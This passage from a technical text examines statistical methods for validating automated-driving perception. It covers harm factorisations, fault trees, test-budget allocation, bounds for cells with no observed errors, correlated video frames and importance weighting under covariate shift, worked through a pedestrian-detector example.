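Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, raise three objections to the factorisation in Annex C.2.

The first problem is that the factorisation omits some conditions. Each factor in a chain of conditional probabilities should be conditioned on all the earlier ones, so the last factor should be P(S | C, E, HB), not P(S | C). Using P(S | C) is correct only if severity doesn't depend on E or HB once control is lost. Suppose field data show that 10% of uncontrolled rear-end situations cause an injury, and that most of these situations occur at town speeds. If the system brakes without cause mainly on highways, where 50% of such situations cause an injury, the factorisation will underestimate the harm about fivefold.

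The second is that the formula has no sum over causes. A harm usually has several possible causes, and their contributions have to be added. Putze and colleagues illustrate this with a truck carrying plates of ice on its roof. An automated car may fail to recognise the load and follow too closely, so that falling ice hits it. It may also plan an evasive manoeuvre badly and hit ice that is already falling. If the manufacturer allowed each of these behaviours the full tolerable rate of injury, the total could be twice that rate.

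Third, the annex treats the three probabilities as known from field data, although they depend on the system. A car will spend more time behind trucks if it can drive itself only while following another vehicle, or if its route planner prefers highways. The frequencies in the weighted sum also depend on the system, so an operational profile recorded with human drivers may be wrong for an automated fleet that chooses other routes.

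Putze and colleagues also note that the standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definition of a triggering condition relies on the term, and that it doesn't formally define the "occurrence" of a triggering condition. A note describes occurrence as the probability of encountering such conditions during operation, and Putze and colleagues propose adopting that wording as the definition.

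In place of the factorisation they propose an upper bound:

P(H) ≤ sum over all T, B, E of P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(H | E, B, T)

H is the harm, T a triggering condition, B a hazardous behaviour and E a hazardous event, meaning a hazard that coincides with a situation in which it can do harm. Each term covers one route from condition to harm, and each probability in it is conditional on all the earlier steps. For a particular severity, each term has one more probability as a factor.

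The probability that at least one of several events occurs can't exceed the sum of their probabilities, so the bound holds even when triggering conditions overlap, although it counts the overlap more than once. The 2.29% obtained by listing night and rain separately is such a bound. The bound is close to the true value if the conditions seldom coincide. If several triggering conditions or behaviours often occur together, it becomes too loose, and a safe system may appear to miss its target.

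Putze and colleagues suggest subtracting the overlaps in that case, but this adds more terms to estimate. With ten routes to the same harm, the full correction has up to 1,023 terms. Dividing the triggering conditions into cells that don't overlap avoids the part of the problem that comes from those conditions.

The bound also assumes that the list of routes is complete. A route that nobody has identified adds nothing to the sum, so the supposed upper bound can be lower than the true probability.

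Engineers can also divide the chain into fewer steps. *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, 2023) shows a version without the hazardous event, leaving the condition, the behaviour and the harm. If the conditions are non-overlapping cells and the behaviour is missing a pedestrian, the first two factors are exactly those multiplied in each term of the weighted sum.

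### Kramer's fault trees

*Identification and Quantification of Hazardous Scenarios for Automated Driving* (Kramer, Neurohr and colleagues, 2020) presents a method developed for the German research project PEGASUS and applies it to the Highway Chauffeur, a conceptual system for driving on German highways at up to 130 km/h.

Kramer and colleagues use a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to the combinations of causes that can produce it. Ordinary fault trees contain faults inside the system, and theirs adds environmental conditions that let an error pass from one component to the next. In one scenario, fog impairs the laser scanner, the car enters a tunnel where the light is bad for the cameras, and a slower car cuts in from outside the front radar's field of view.

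The method uses two numbers for each condition: its exposure, which is the probability of meeting it per hour of driving, and an error rate, which is the probability that the error propagates when the condition is present. It multiplies the exposures and error rates within each combination of conditions, adds the products for combinations that lead to the same hazard, and multiplies the sum by the probability of the basic scenario. The result falls into one of four classes, with boundaries at 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ per hour.

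The method also works in reverse, to find how good a component must be. Suppose a hazard may occur with a probability of at most 10⁻⁵ per hour, the basic scenario has a probability of 0.1, and two combinations of conditions lead to the hazard. Each combination may contribute half of the permitted hazard probability. If one of them consists of fog and a tunnel entrance, each with an exposure of 0.01, the product of the two error rates may be at most 0.5.

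These figures are invented, but they show how much the result depends on multiplying the exposures. If tunnels are more common in mountains where fog is also more common, the two might coincide ten times as often as the product suggests. The product of the error rates could then be at most 0.05. Kramer and colleagues' result is not an upper bound when conditions tend to occur together, although they call it one. Their procedure includes a search for common causes, but the formula has no term for any dependence it finds.

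They leave the user to supply the numbers. Exposures should come from representative data if possible, and otherwise from catalogues or expert judgement. If the error rate for a condition is unknown, they set it to 1, as though the condition always caused the error. This is cautious but can produce a bound above 1, which they treat as a sign that the inputs need refining. De Gelder and colleagues criticise the method for not explaining how to estimate the probabilities.

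### De Gelder's product of exposure, severity and controllability

De Gelder and colleagues do estimate most of their factors from data. They define the risk of a scenario category as the expected number of such scenarios per hour times the probability that one leads to a moderate or worse injury. To match the vocabulary of the standards, they split this into three factors:

risk = exposure × severity × controllability

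Severity is the probability of injury if no human driver can step in. Controllability is the fraction of that probability that remains when a driver can step in, so a value of 1 means that the driver does not reduce the probability of injury.

De Gelder and colleagues' case study concerns adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the car ahead. Twenty experienced drivers each drove a 50 km route six times, producing 63 hours of data. In these data, the researchers counted 1,300 cases of a leading car braking, 297 cut-ins and 291 approaches to a slower car. They simulated 10,000 variations of each type, then ran more simulations that concentrated on dangerous variations and weighted the results to correct for that emphasis.

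| Scenario | Times per hour | Injury probability per scenario | Injuries per hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leading car brakes | 20.6 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Another car cuts in | 4.71 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.75 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Approach to a slower car | 4.62 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Cut-ins are less than a quarter as common as braking by the leading car but carry three times the risk. In the simulations, the driver almost never prevented the injury in a cut-in but almost always prevented it when approaching a slower car. The three risks add up to about one injury in 43,000 hours, which is an upper bound because the categories can overlap. The estimate in the last row is very uncertain, with a standard error almost as large as the estimate itself.

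The study also examined two triggering conditions. Limiting the car's braking to 3 m/s², as a slippery road might, increased the risk about fiftyfold when the leading car braked but made little difference when another car cut in. Poor visibility, which limited the driver's view to 60 metres but left the radar unaffected, increased the risk only when the car was approaching a slower one.

These figures are risks given that the condition is present, since de Gelder and colleagues did not estimate how often it occurs. They would multiply these risks by the condition's frequency if it were independent of the scenario, but acknowledge that independence may be hard to justify. Suppose that slippery roads limit braking 1% of the time. If the leading car brakes equally often in all conditions, the fiftyfold increase raises the overall risk in that scenario by about half. If 2% of its braking happens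 on slippery roads, the overall risk roughly doubles.

The exposure counts come from daytime drives in good weather, so they may not suit a system that also operates at night. Putze and colleagues object that the counts come from human drivers, whereas the scenarios a car meets depend partly on how it drives. De Gelder and colleagues do not determine how many scenario categories a full assessment would need. They mention an existing list of 67 as a starting point and expect a complex operational design domain to require more.

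### Cells or triggering conditions

Putze and Kramer both start from conditions that trigger a failure, and someone must first identify those conditions. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue, partly for practical reasons, that error rates within groups of conditions are enough. To prove that a feature of an image caused a miss, an engineer would need a second image that differs only in that feature, and such an image may be impossible to make. Adding artificial rain to a whole dataset and measuring the change in the error rate is easier, but this won't work for every condition. Czarnecki and Kuwajima also don't think current methods for explaining neural networks' decisions are good enough to support a safety case.

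Cells also capture how conditions interact. *When and How Severely* (2026) reports that, in tests of driving models with sensor noise as the triggering condition, a single noise limit for all six scenarios was too strict for four of them. Similarly, a weighted sum that gave sensor noise one frequency and one effect would miss the differences between scenarios, while separate cells for noise in each scenario would preserve them.

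Looking for causes is still useful. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) describes a cruise control system whose radar has too narrow a field of view for curves, so it is late to detect a slower vehicle ahead. An engineer who had only the error rate for curved roads would know that it was high, but knowing the cause would also let them fit a radar with a wider field of view, or use a map to work out how many curves on a new route are sharp enough to cause trouble.

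Knowing why errors occur also helps to decide whether a measured error rate will hold elsewhere. If the pedestrian detector's misses on dry nights come from unlit streets, which the four cells do not show, the 3% applies only to a fleet that drives on unlit streets as often as the test vehicles did.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept that knowing causes can help with repairs and strengthen a safety case. They also suggest using lists of known triggering conditions to decide where to draw cell boundaries and which test data to collect. This seems the best way to use both approaches, because the weighted sum needs only cells, but a known cause can show which cells to split.

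## How much test data each condition needs

The estimate of 1.79% for the pedestrian detector's field error rate comes from a limited number of test encounters, and a second test of the same size would give a somewhat different figure. If the company knows the shares in use exactly and each encounter is an independent trial, the variance of the weighted sum is

variance = sum over all cells of P(cell)² × p × (1 − p) / n

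Here p is the cell's conditional error rate and n is the number of test encounters in the cell. The usual variance of an observed error rate is p × (1 − p) / n. Multiplying a rate by the cell's share in use multiplies its variance by the square of that share, and the variances add because no encounter belongs to two cells.

| Cell | Share in use | Conditional error rate | Test encounters | Part of the variance |
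|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Day-dry | 60% | 0.5% | 7,000 | 8% |
| Day-rain | 6% | 2% | 1,500 | 1% |
| Night-dry | 29% | 3% | 1,300 | 57% |
| Night-rain | 5% | 10% | 200 | 34% |

The total variance is 3.31 × 10⁻⁶. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.18 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4% to 2.2%. Rainy nights account for a third of the variance but only 2% of the test data. The company has far more dry-day encounters than it needs, since discarding half of them would raise the standard error only from 0.18 to 0.19 points.

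### Dividing a fixed test budget

Suppose the company could choose a new set of 10,000 encounters. Adding one encounter to a cell that has n lowers the variance of the overall estimate by about (share in use × standard deviation)² / n², where the standard deviation within the cell is the square root of p × (1 − p) and p is the cell's error rate. In the best division, this reduction is the same for every cell, since otherwise moving an encounter from one cell to another would lower the variance further. The number of encounters in each cell should therefore be proportional to its share in use times its standard deviation. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, and *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces it to a 1934 paper by Neyman.

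| Cell | Share in use × standard deviation | Present test | Best division |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Day-dry | 0.60 × 0.0705 = 0.0423 | 7,000 | 3,670 |
| Day-rain | 0.06 × 0.1400 = 0.0084 | 1,500 | 730 |
| Night-dry | 0.29 × 0.1706 = 0.0495 | 1,300 | 4,300 |
| Night-rain | 0.05 × 0.3000 = 0.0150 | 200 | 1,300 |

The new division cuts the variance by a factor of 2.5 and the standard error to 0.12 points. With the old mix, the company would need about 25,000 encounters for the same precision. Most of the gain comes from matching the test's mix of conditions to the mix in use. A test that did only this, with 6,000, 600, 2,900 and 500 encounters, would cut the variance by a factor of 1.9.

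Experiments with language models also suggest that the further gain is modest. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) compares ways to choose which benchmark questions to label. Dividing the questions into groups and sampling each in proportion to its size reduced the mean squared error to 91% of that of plain random sampling, and an approximate Neyman allocation reduced it to about 84%. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) finds that the same principle can help or harm, depending on the pool of examples and the automatic scores that set the quotas.

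The redesigned test would produce about 290 misses, a raw error rate of 2.9%. That is further from the field error rate than the original test's 1.24%, so the company would have to report the weighted figure. The new division of test data is also meant only to make the overall estimate precise. A company that needs a precise rate for rainy days should not cut the number of rainy-day examples from 1,500 to 730.

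Neyman allocation requires the error rates the test is supposed to measure. *Position* (2025) describes the usual solution, which is to run a small pilot test, estimate the standard deviations from it, and use them to divide the remaining tests. If the pilot has no misses in a cell, that cell's estimated standard deviation is zero and it gets no further tests, so it is sensible to set a minimum for every cell.

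The shares in use may also be wrong. Suppose rainy nights make up 10% of encounters instead of 5%, and dry nights 24% instead of 29%. The variance under the planned division would be only about 13% above the minimum for the correct shares. The effect on the estimate would be much greater. The company would still report 1.79% when the true rate is 2.14%, a gap of three standard errors that more testing would not shrink. If the company later learned the correct shares, it could recalculate the rate from the same results, with a standard error of 0.13 points under the new division and 0.25 under the old one.

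Errors in the shares matter most when testers have barely sampled a cell. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, give an example with 3,000 failure-free tests over five classes of demand, one of which received only six tests. If that class makes up 10.2% of demands in use instead of 0.2%, their formula raises the upper limit on the failure probability from 0.1% to 5.1%. Adding 300 tests of that class in advance would have kept the limit at about 0.22%.

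### Cells with no observed errors

When a cell has no misses, the variance formula gives zero, even though the test hasn't proved that the detector never fails there. Even with a few misses, an interval built from the standard error can be too narrow, as *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) showed in simulations of very small subgroups.

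Suppose that 30 of the 200 rainy-night encounters took place under bright street lighting, and that the detector missed none of them. The upper 95% limit follows the same reasoning as the formula for failure-free test hours: it is the error rate p at which a clean result would have a probability of just 5%. For n encounters:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. For 30 encounters it gives 10%, and the exact formula gives 9.5%. The clean result is therefore barely enough to show that the detector does better under street lights than on rainy nights in general. *R-BED* (2026) lists how many clean trials common targets require: 29 for a rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The trials must be independent and come from the conditions of use.

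An upper limit is suitable for a claim that the rate is no worse than some value, but it is too high to serve as a best estimate. A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior distribution, which expresses what the tester believed before the test. If every rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely, then after k misses in n encounters each possible rate p has a weight proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The average of p under these weights is

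(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The estimate for the street-lit encounters is thus 1/32, or 3.1%. BMW uses this formula in its calculation for a traffic-jam driving system. The formula changes the estimate little in large cells, where 20 misses in 200 encounters give 21/202, or 10.4%, instead of 10%. In *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, Miller, Morell and colleagues developed Bayesian formulas for software that also work when some inputs are more likely than others. With these formulas, testers can adjust the estimate if their assumptions about the input probabilities change.

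The formula can give very pessimistic estimates when cells contain few encounters, because the uniform prior implies an expected error rate of 50% before any testing. After 10,000 encounters without a miss, the estimate for a single cell is 0.01%. If the company divided the same encounters into 1,000 cells of ten, the estimate for each cell, and so for the total, would be 1/12, or 8.3%. With a prior based on an earlier version of the detector, the estimate would depend less on how finely the company divides the encounters, but the company would have to justify that prior.

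### Upper limits over many cells

The number of cells is the product of the numbers of categories, so it grows quickly. Three levels of light, four kinds of weather, three degrees of occlusion and three distances make 108 cells, and one more yes-or-no condition makes 216. Showing that the error rate is below 1% in each of 108 cells takes at least 299 error-free encounters per cell, or 32,292 in total. Some combinations will also be very rare. If a combination accounts for 1 in 10,000 encounters, a fleet that meets ten pedestrians an hour must drive about 300,000 hours to collect 299 examples of it.

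Small cells need not make the weighted sum much less precise. If each cell is tested in proportion to its share in use, dividing the cells further doesn't increase the variance of the total. But calculating an upper limit for each cell and adding the limits, weighted by share, can give a total that is much too high. Suppose there are 100 equally common cells, each with 100 encounters and no errors. By the rule of three, each cell's limit is 3%, so the weighted sum is also 3%. Applying the same rule to all 10,000 encounters together gives a limit of 0.03%.

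The sum is so high because it assumes that the miss rate in every cell is at its limit at once. If the detector missed 3% of pedestrians in every cell, the chance of 10,000 encounters without a miss would be about 1 in 10¹³². To be 95% confident that all 100 limits hold together, an engineer must use 99.95% confidence for each, which raises the sum to 7.6%. *ShiftGuard* (2026) applies the same requirement to an image classifier with 315 simultaneous limits, where certifying an error rate of 5% takes 171 examples without an error, compared with 59 for a single limit.

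Bishop and Povyakalo derive a much tighter limit for the case where no cell has a failure. They consider every combination of cell error rates that would produce an entirely clean test with a probability of at least 5%, and look for the combination with the highest weighted sum. Under a slightly cautious approximation, these are the combinations in which the sum of n × p over all cells is at most 3. The worst case puts this whole allowance in the cell with the most use per test:

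upper limit = 3 × the largest value of P(cell) / n

For the 100 equal cells this gives 0.03%, the same as without the division. If the pedestrian detector had made no errors in its 10,000 encounters, the largest ratio would be 0.05/200, for rainy nights, and the limit would be 0.075%. Adding the four separate limits would give 0.18%. At 95% confidence, the method needs at least three tests in the worst cell. It doesn't apply once the detector has missed a pedestrian, and the real detector did so 124 times.

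### Borrowing information from other cells

Statisticians who estimate rates for small districts from national surveys often combine each district's own data with a prediction based on the other districts. Researchers have recently applied this approach to machine-learning tests. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) found that three estimators of this general kind were substantially more accurate than separate estimates for each subgroup, but it left reliable inference for two of them to later work.

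Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, take up the intervals as well. They test the language model phi-4 on 9,324 questions of 34 types, but let each estimator see the results for only 932 of them, about 27 per type. The final estimate for each type is

γ × own estimate + (1 − γ) × prediction, with γ = σ² / (σ² + d)

where d is the variance of the type's own estimate and σ² measures how far the types usually depart from the prediction. A type with few labels has a large d, so its estimate relies more on the prediction. The typical error fell from 8.2 percentage points to 5.9, about as much as doubling the number of labels would achieve. The 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time.

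Most of this improvement came from data on how many earlier models had answered each question correctly, and little came from pulling the estimates toward a common average. A company testing a pedestrian detector could similarly use the miss rates of its previous detector.

I would be cautious about using smoothed estimates for a dangerous cell. Suppose the prediction for rainy nights is 4.5%, the sum of the separate effects of darkness and rain, but the detector missed 10% in the test, with a standard error of 2.1 points. If cells usually differ from their predictions by about 2.1 points as well, γ is one half and the smoothed estimate is 7.25%. The method would hide part of a real interaction between darkness and rain. A cell with no misses has the opposite problem, because its estimated variance is zero and the formula would leave its error rate at zero without any smoothing. Kawano and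 colleagues note that their approximation is weakest in the smallest groups.

Good coverage on average also doesn't guarantee good coverage in each cell. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) warns that this kind of smoothing can make intervals for a single task invalid, and proposes borrowing information only to recalibrate the automatic predictions. *Calibrating hierarchical Bayesian domain inference for a proportion* (2025) adjusts the intervals for small groups, which makes their coverage more reliable but the intervals slightly wider.

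### Why video frames are not independent trials

All these formulas assume independent trials, so testers can't apply them directly to successive video frames. The validation set of nuScenes, a public driving dataset, has 6,019 annotated frames, but *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that they come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. The roughly 40 frames in a scene show the same street in the same weather, with many of the same people.

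The variance of a total is the sum of the separate variances plus the covariances between all pairs. For m frames with equal variance and a correlation of ρ between the errors in any two of them, this is larger than the variance for independent frames by the factor

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The design effect ranges from 1, when ρ is 0, to m, when ρ is 1 and a whole scene gives no more information than a single frame. With 40 frames per scene and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 20.5. The 6,019 frames then have an effective sample size of about 290, so they give the same precision as 290 independent frames. If the detector made no errors in them, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its error rate near 1%, whereas treating every frame as independent would give 0.05%.

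The correlation can differ between pairs. *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (2026), on systems that track a vehicle's own position, gives an example in which the correlation between two scans fades as the time between them grows. Consecutive scans have a correlation of 0.99, and the variance of the average over 1,000 scans is 179 times what it would be if the scans were independent. The correct confidence interval is therefore 13 times as wide as one that assumes independence.

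Testers can avoid guessing the correlation by treating whole scenes as the units. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* draws 150 scenes at random with replacement, keeps all the frames of each, and recalculates the result. Repeating this 2,000 times shows how much the result varies. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) averages the results within each recorded sequence and counts sequences. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the dependence within groups from the data. If a test has no errors, these methods can't estimate that dependence, so the cautious choice is to count scenes.

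Counting encounters, as in the running example, removes the dependence between frames of the same pedestrian, but results for different pedestrians may still be correlated. Suppose the 200 rainy-night encounters came from ten evenings of 20 encounters each, with a correlation of 0.1 within an evening. The design effect is then 2.9, so the 200 encounters give about as much information as 69 independent ones. The standard error of the total rises from 0.18 to 0.23 points, and rainy nights now account for 60% of the variance. Driving on more evenings would reduce the error more than recording more pedestrians per evening.

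### Proposals for reducing test driving

The number of test hours for rare failures is so large that manufacturers look for ways to reduce it. In their 2025 paper, Betschinske and colleagues review ten such approaches for driver assistance and automated driving. Three of them are the two ways of factorising a rate and the option of accepting less confidence. The other seven are:

| Approach | How it could save driving | Main obstacle |
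|---|---|---|
| Redundant channels | Each of several independent channels has to meet only a weaker target | The channels may share weaknesses |
| Sequential testing | A test can continue after a failure | It rarely shortens a failure-free test |
| Bayesian statistics | Knowledge of earlier vehicles replaces some driving | Experts have no standard way to turn that knowledge into a prior |
| High-yield routes | Test vehicles drive where failures are most likely | Someone must correct the result for the choice of route |
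| Extreme value analysis | Near misses indicate how often failures occur | The result depends on how one measures a near miss |
| Virtual field test | New software runs on old recordings | A change of sensors can make the recordings unsuitable |
| Scenario-based testing | Simulations or track tests replace road driving | The literature has no agreed threshold for sufficient coverage |

The paper gives no overall figure for the saving, and for several approaches it finds little or none. Sequential testing can pass a system after less failure-free driving than the standard formula requires, but only if the manufacturer accepts a high risk of rejecting a good system. When the test has 99% confidence, that risk is about 92% or more. The practical advantage of sequential testing is that one failure doesn't force the manufacturer to start again.

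The test distance saved by using Bayesian statistics depends on the prior. A uniform prior gives the same distance as the standard formula. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to rates near zero and would reduce the distance by 36% at 95% confidence, even though it adds no evidence about the vehicle. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the uniform prior until there is an accepted way to include other knowledge.

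Testing on high-yield routes follows the same idea as testing more on rainy nights and then weighting the results. The weighting is simple with four cells of known frequency, but a route has many properties that could affect the vehicle, and their joint distribution is hard to model. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had combined such routes with the statistical correction. They also warn against choosing routes just because they correlate with failures.

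Extreme value analysis has the best evidence of reducing the amount of test driving. Earlier studies used it to estimate collisions from how close vehicles came to colliding in ordinary driving. The estimates agreed with traffic statistics and required much less driving than a failure-free test, but they varied considerably with the measure of closeness. Betschinske and colleagues consider this approach and the factorisation of hazardous behaviour especially worth pursuing, because both examine what precedes a failure. They conclude that none of the alternatives can fully replace field testing. Even scenario-based testing would probably need field data to check which scenarios it has covered.

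## Reweighting individual test examples

The weighted sum treats all encounters in a cell alike, so it can't correct for differences within the cell, such as heavier rain in use than in the test. Importance weighting applies the same correction to each test example individually. An example's importance weight is the probability of that input in use divided by its probability in the test set. An input that is three times as common in use as in the test counts three times.

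### The weighted estimate

Let e(x) be 1 if the component gets input x wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The field error rate is the sum of e(x) over all inputs, each multiplied by its probability in use. Multiplying and dividing by the probability in the test gives

field error rate = sum of p_use(x) × e(x) = sum of p_test(x) × w(x) × e(x), with w(x) = p_use(x) / p_test(x)

The last expression is the average of w × e over inputs that occur as often as they do in the test, so an engineer can estimate it from n test examples:

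plain estimate = (1 / n) × sum of wᵢ × eᵢ

The self-normalised form divides by the total weight instead of n:

self-normalised estimate = (sum of wᵢ × eᵢ) / (sum of wᵢ)

True weights average 1 over the test distribution, so the two estimates agree when the test set is large. The self-normalised estimate is slightly biased in small samples, but it can't exceed 100%, and it works even if the engineer knows the weights only up to a constant factor.

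*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) used this ratio to weight examples when fitting a statistical model. In fitting, the weights matter mainly if the model is too simple to express the true relationship, because a flexible enough model will learn the same relationship from either mix of inputs, given enough data. In testing, the weights matter whenever the model's error rate differs between kinds of input, even if the model is flexible.

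The weighted sum over cells is the simplest case, in which all examples in a cell have the same weight.

| Cell | Importance weight | Test encounters | Misses | Weighted misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Day-dry | 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.86 | 7,000 | 35 | 30 |
| Day-rain | 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.40 | 1,500 | 30 | 12 |
| Night-dry | 0.29 / 0.13 = 2.23 | 1,300 | 39 | 87 |
| Night-rain | 0.05 / 0.02 = 2.50 | 200 | 20 | 50 |
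| All | | 10,000 | 124 | 179 |

The weights add up to 10,000, so both forms give 1.79%, as before.

Unequal weights reduce precision, because the result depends more heavily on fewer examples. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of wᵢ)² / (sum of wᵢ²)

For the pedestrian detector, the effective sample size is 10,000² / 13,102, or about 7,630. This is too high because the formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the errors, while the largest weights here belong to the night cells, where misses are more common and the results vary more. The weighted estimate has a standard error of 0.18 percentage points, the same as would come from about 5,300 encounters drawn at random from use.

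### What weighting requires

The calculation works only under covariate shift, where inputs become more or less common but the relation between an input and its correct answer stays the same. For example, a camera might record a faint upright shape in fog, and the same image could show either a pedestrian or a signpost. In the test area, the shape is a pedestrian 10% of the time. In the fleet's city, which has few signposts, it is a pedestrian 60% of the time. A component that always answers "no pedestrian" to this image is wrong 10% of the time in the test and 60% in use. But the image is equally common in both places, so its weight is 1 and the estimate stays at 10%.

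The requirement is harder to meet when the weights depend on only a few features of the input. For example, if unlit streets are more common in use than in the test set, weights based only on the condition "night-dry" can't correct for the difference. Weights based on the full image could in principle, because the image shows whether a street is lit.

The test set must also contain every kind of input that occurs in use. Suppose that 10% of the fleet's encounters take place in snow, where the detector misses 20%, and that the other 90% have the usual mix. The true field error rate is 0.9 × 1.79% + 0.1 × 20%, or 3.6%. If the test set has no snow, the plain estimate is 1.61% and the self-normalised estimate is 1.79%. With exact weights, the average weight in the plain form is 0.9 instead of 1, which suggests that the test set lacks some kind of input. Self-normalising hides this shortfall because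 it rescales the weights to average 1.

The covariate shift assumption can fail because of faulty data as well as a change in the world. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. They measured each method's error in estimating the model's F1 score, which combines the share of cancellations the model finds with the share of its warnings that are right.

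| What changed | Error if one assumes no change | Error with importance weighting |
|---|---:|---:|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| A data fault recorded half the customers as inactive | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 |

In the original data, customers with no recorded activity really were inactive and often cancelled. After the fault, many customers recorded as inactive were still using the service. Weighting gave more importance to the truly inactive customers from the original data, which made the estimate worse than no correction. A rain sensor stuck on "wet" would distort the pedestrian calculation in the same way. Leest and colleagues propose reproducing known data faults in the labelled data before weighting for the change in customers, which generally improved the estimates in their experiments.

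### Estimating weights from images

With four cells, the engineer finds each weight by dividing the cell's share in use by its share in the test. With camera images, counting fails because almost every image is unique. Estimating each image's probability in use and in the test, then dividing, also tends to work badly. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* explains that estimating a probability density is itself hard, and recommends estimating the ratio directly.

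The most common way is to train a second model, separate from the detector, to tell test images from field images. The field images need no labels. The steps are:

1. Mark the test images 0 and the field images 1, and combine them.
2. Train a classifier to output h(x), the probability that image x came from the field.
3. Give each test image the weight (number of test images / number of field images) × h(x) / (1 − h(x)).
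4. Calculate the weighted error rate of the detector on the test images.

Step 3 follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a classifier is given 10,000 test encounters, 200 of them on rainy nights, and 2,000 field encounters, about 100 of them on rainy nights. If it can distinguish only the four cells, it should give a rainy-night encounter a probability of one third of coming from the field. The odds are then 0.5, and multiplying them by 10,000 / 2,000 gives 2.5, the weight in the table. A classifier given the whole image could also learn that downpours are more typical of the field than drizzle, and give them more weight.

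As with fleet logs, the weights for difficult conditions will be too low if the vehicles save images only when the detector reports a pedestrian.

Other methods fit the weights without a classifier. Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Mandoline*, describe three of them:

- Kernel mean matching chooses weights that make the averages of many features of the test images equal to the averages in the field.
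- Least-squares importance fitting chooses a function r(x) that is as close as possible to the true ratio in squared error. The true ratio is unknown, but when one expands the square, the only terms that depend on r are the average of r² over the test images and the average of r over the field images, and both can be calculated.
- The Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) makes the average logarithm of the weights over the field images as high as possible, while keeping the average weight over the test images at 1. This brings the reweighted test distribution as close as it can to the field distribution, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions.

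### Why weights explode in high dimensions

Describing an image in more detail makes the covariate-shift assumption more plausible but also makes the weights more extreme. Suppose an image has d independent yes-or-no features, each present in 50% of test images and 60% of field images. Each feature multiplies the weight by 1.2 if present and by 0.8 if absent. The average squared factor is (1.44 + 0.64) / 2 = 1.04, so the effective sample size is n / 1.04ᵈ.

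| Features | Effective sample size of 10,000 examples |
|---:|---:|
| 10 | 6,760 |
| 100 | 200 |
| 200 | 4 |

Each feature has changed only slightly, but the weights become extreme because these small differences multiply. This happens even if none of the features affects the detector's errors. With 200 features, an engineer who calculated the effective sample size from the actual test set would probably get a higher figure, because the inputs with the largest weights are too rare to appear in it.

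A feature whose values in the test and in use don't overlap is worse. In an example by Chen and colleagues, one feature affects the model's errors and shifts moderately, while a second has no effect on the errors but lies between 0 and 1 in the test and between −1 and 0 in use. No test input could occur in use, so all the weights are zero and the estimated error rate is zero. The same would happen if the fleet's new cameras stamped the time in the corner of each image and the test cameras didn't, because a classifier trained to tell test images from field images would learn to use the timestamp instead of the rain.

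These examples use the true ratio, and estimating it adds error. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) considers two bell curves centred at m and −m, for which the logarithm of the true ratio is 2m × x. If finite samples from the two curves happen not to overlap, the classifier can separate them perfectly, and the best-fitting slope is infinite instead of 2m. Estimating the ratio in a suitable feature space, where the distributions overlap more, reduces the problem.

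Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call such a gap between two distributions a density chasm. They found that classifiers typically estimate the density ratio well only if the Kullback-Leibler divergence is below about 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms). At 20 nats, a typical ratio is around e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, and in high dimensions the divergence can easily reach hundreds of nats. More data helps little; in one test, with a model that could express the true ratio exactly, the error fell only linearly as the sample grew exponentially.

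Rhodes and colleagues construct a chain of intermediate datasets between the two original ones, estimate the ratio between each dataset and the next, then multiply the ratios. This gives much better estimates of large ratios, but even correct large ratios are a problem for test results, since a few examples would still have nearly all the weight. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) reports that a newer kind of estimator also performs poorly where two distributions barely overlap. It suggests plotting a histogram of the logarithms of the ratios, which makes exploding values easy to see.

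Engineers often cap large weights to make the estimate more stable. In the running example, a cap of 2 would reduce the weights of both night cells and lower the self-normalised estimate from 1.79% to 1.67%. The capped estimate is too low because the conditions with the largest weights also have the most misses. An engineer who applies the cap is in effect assuming that field conditions are easier than the data suggest.

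### Weights on slices

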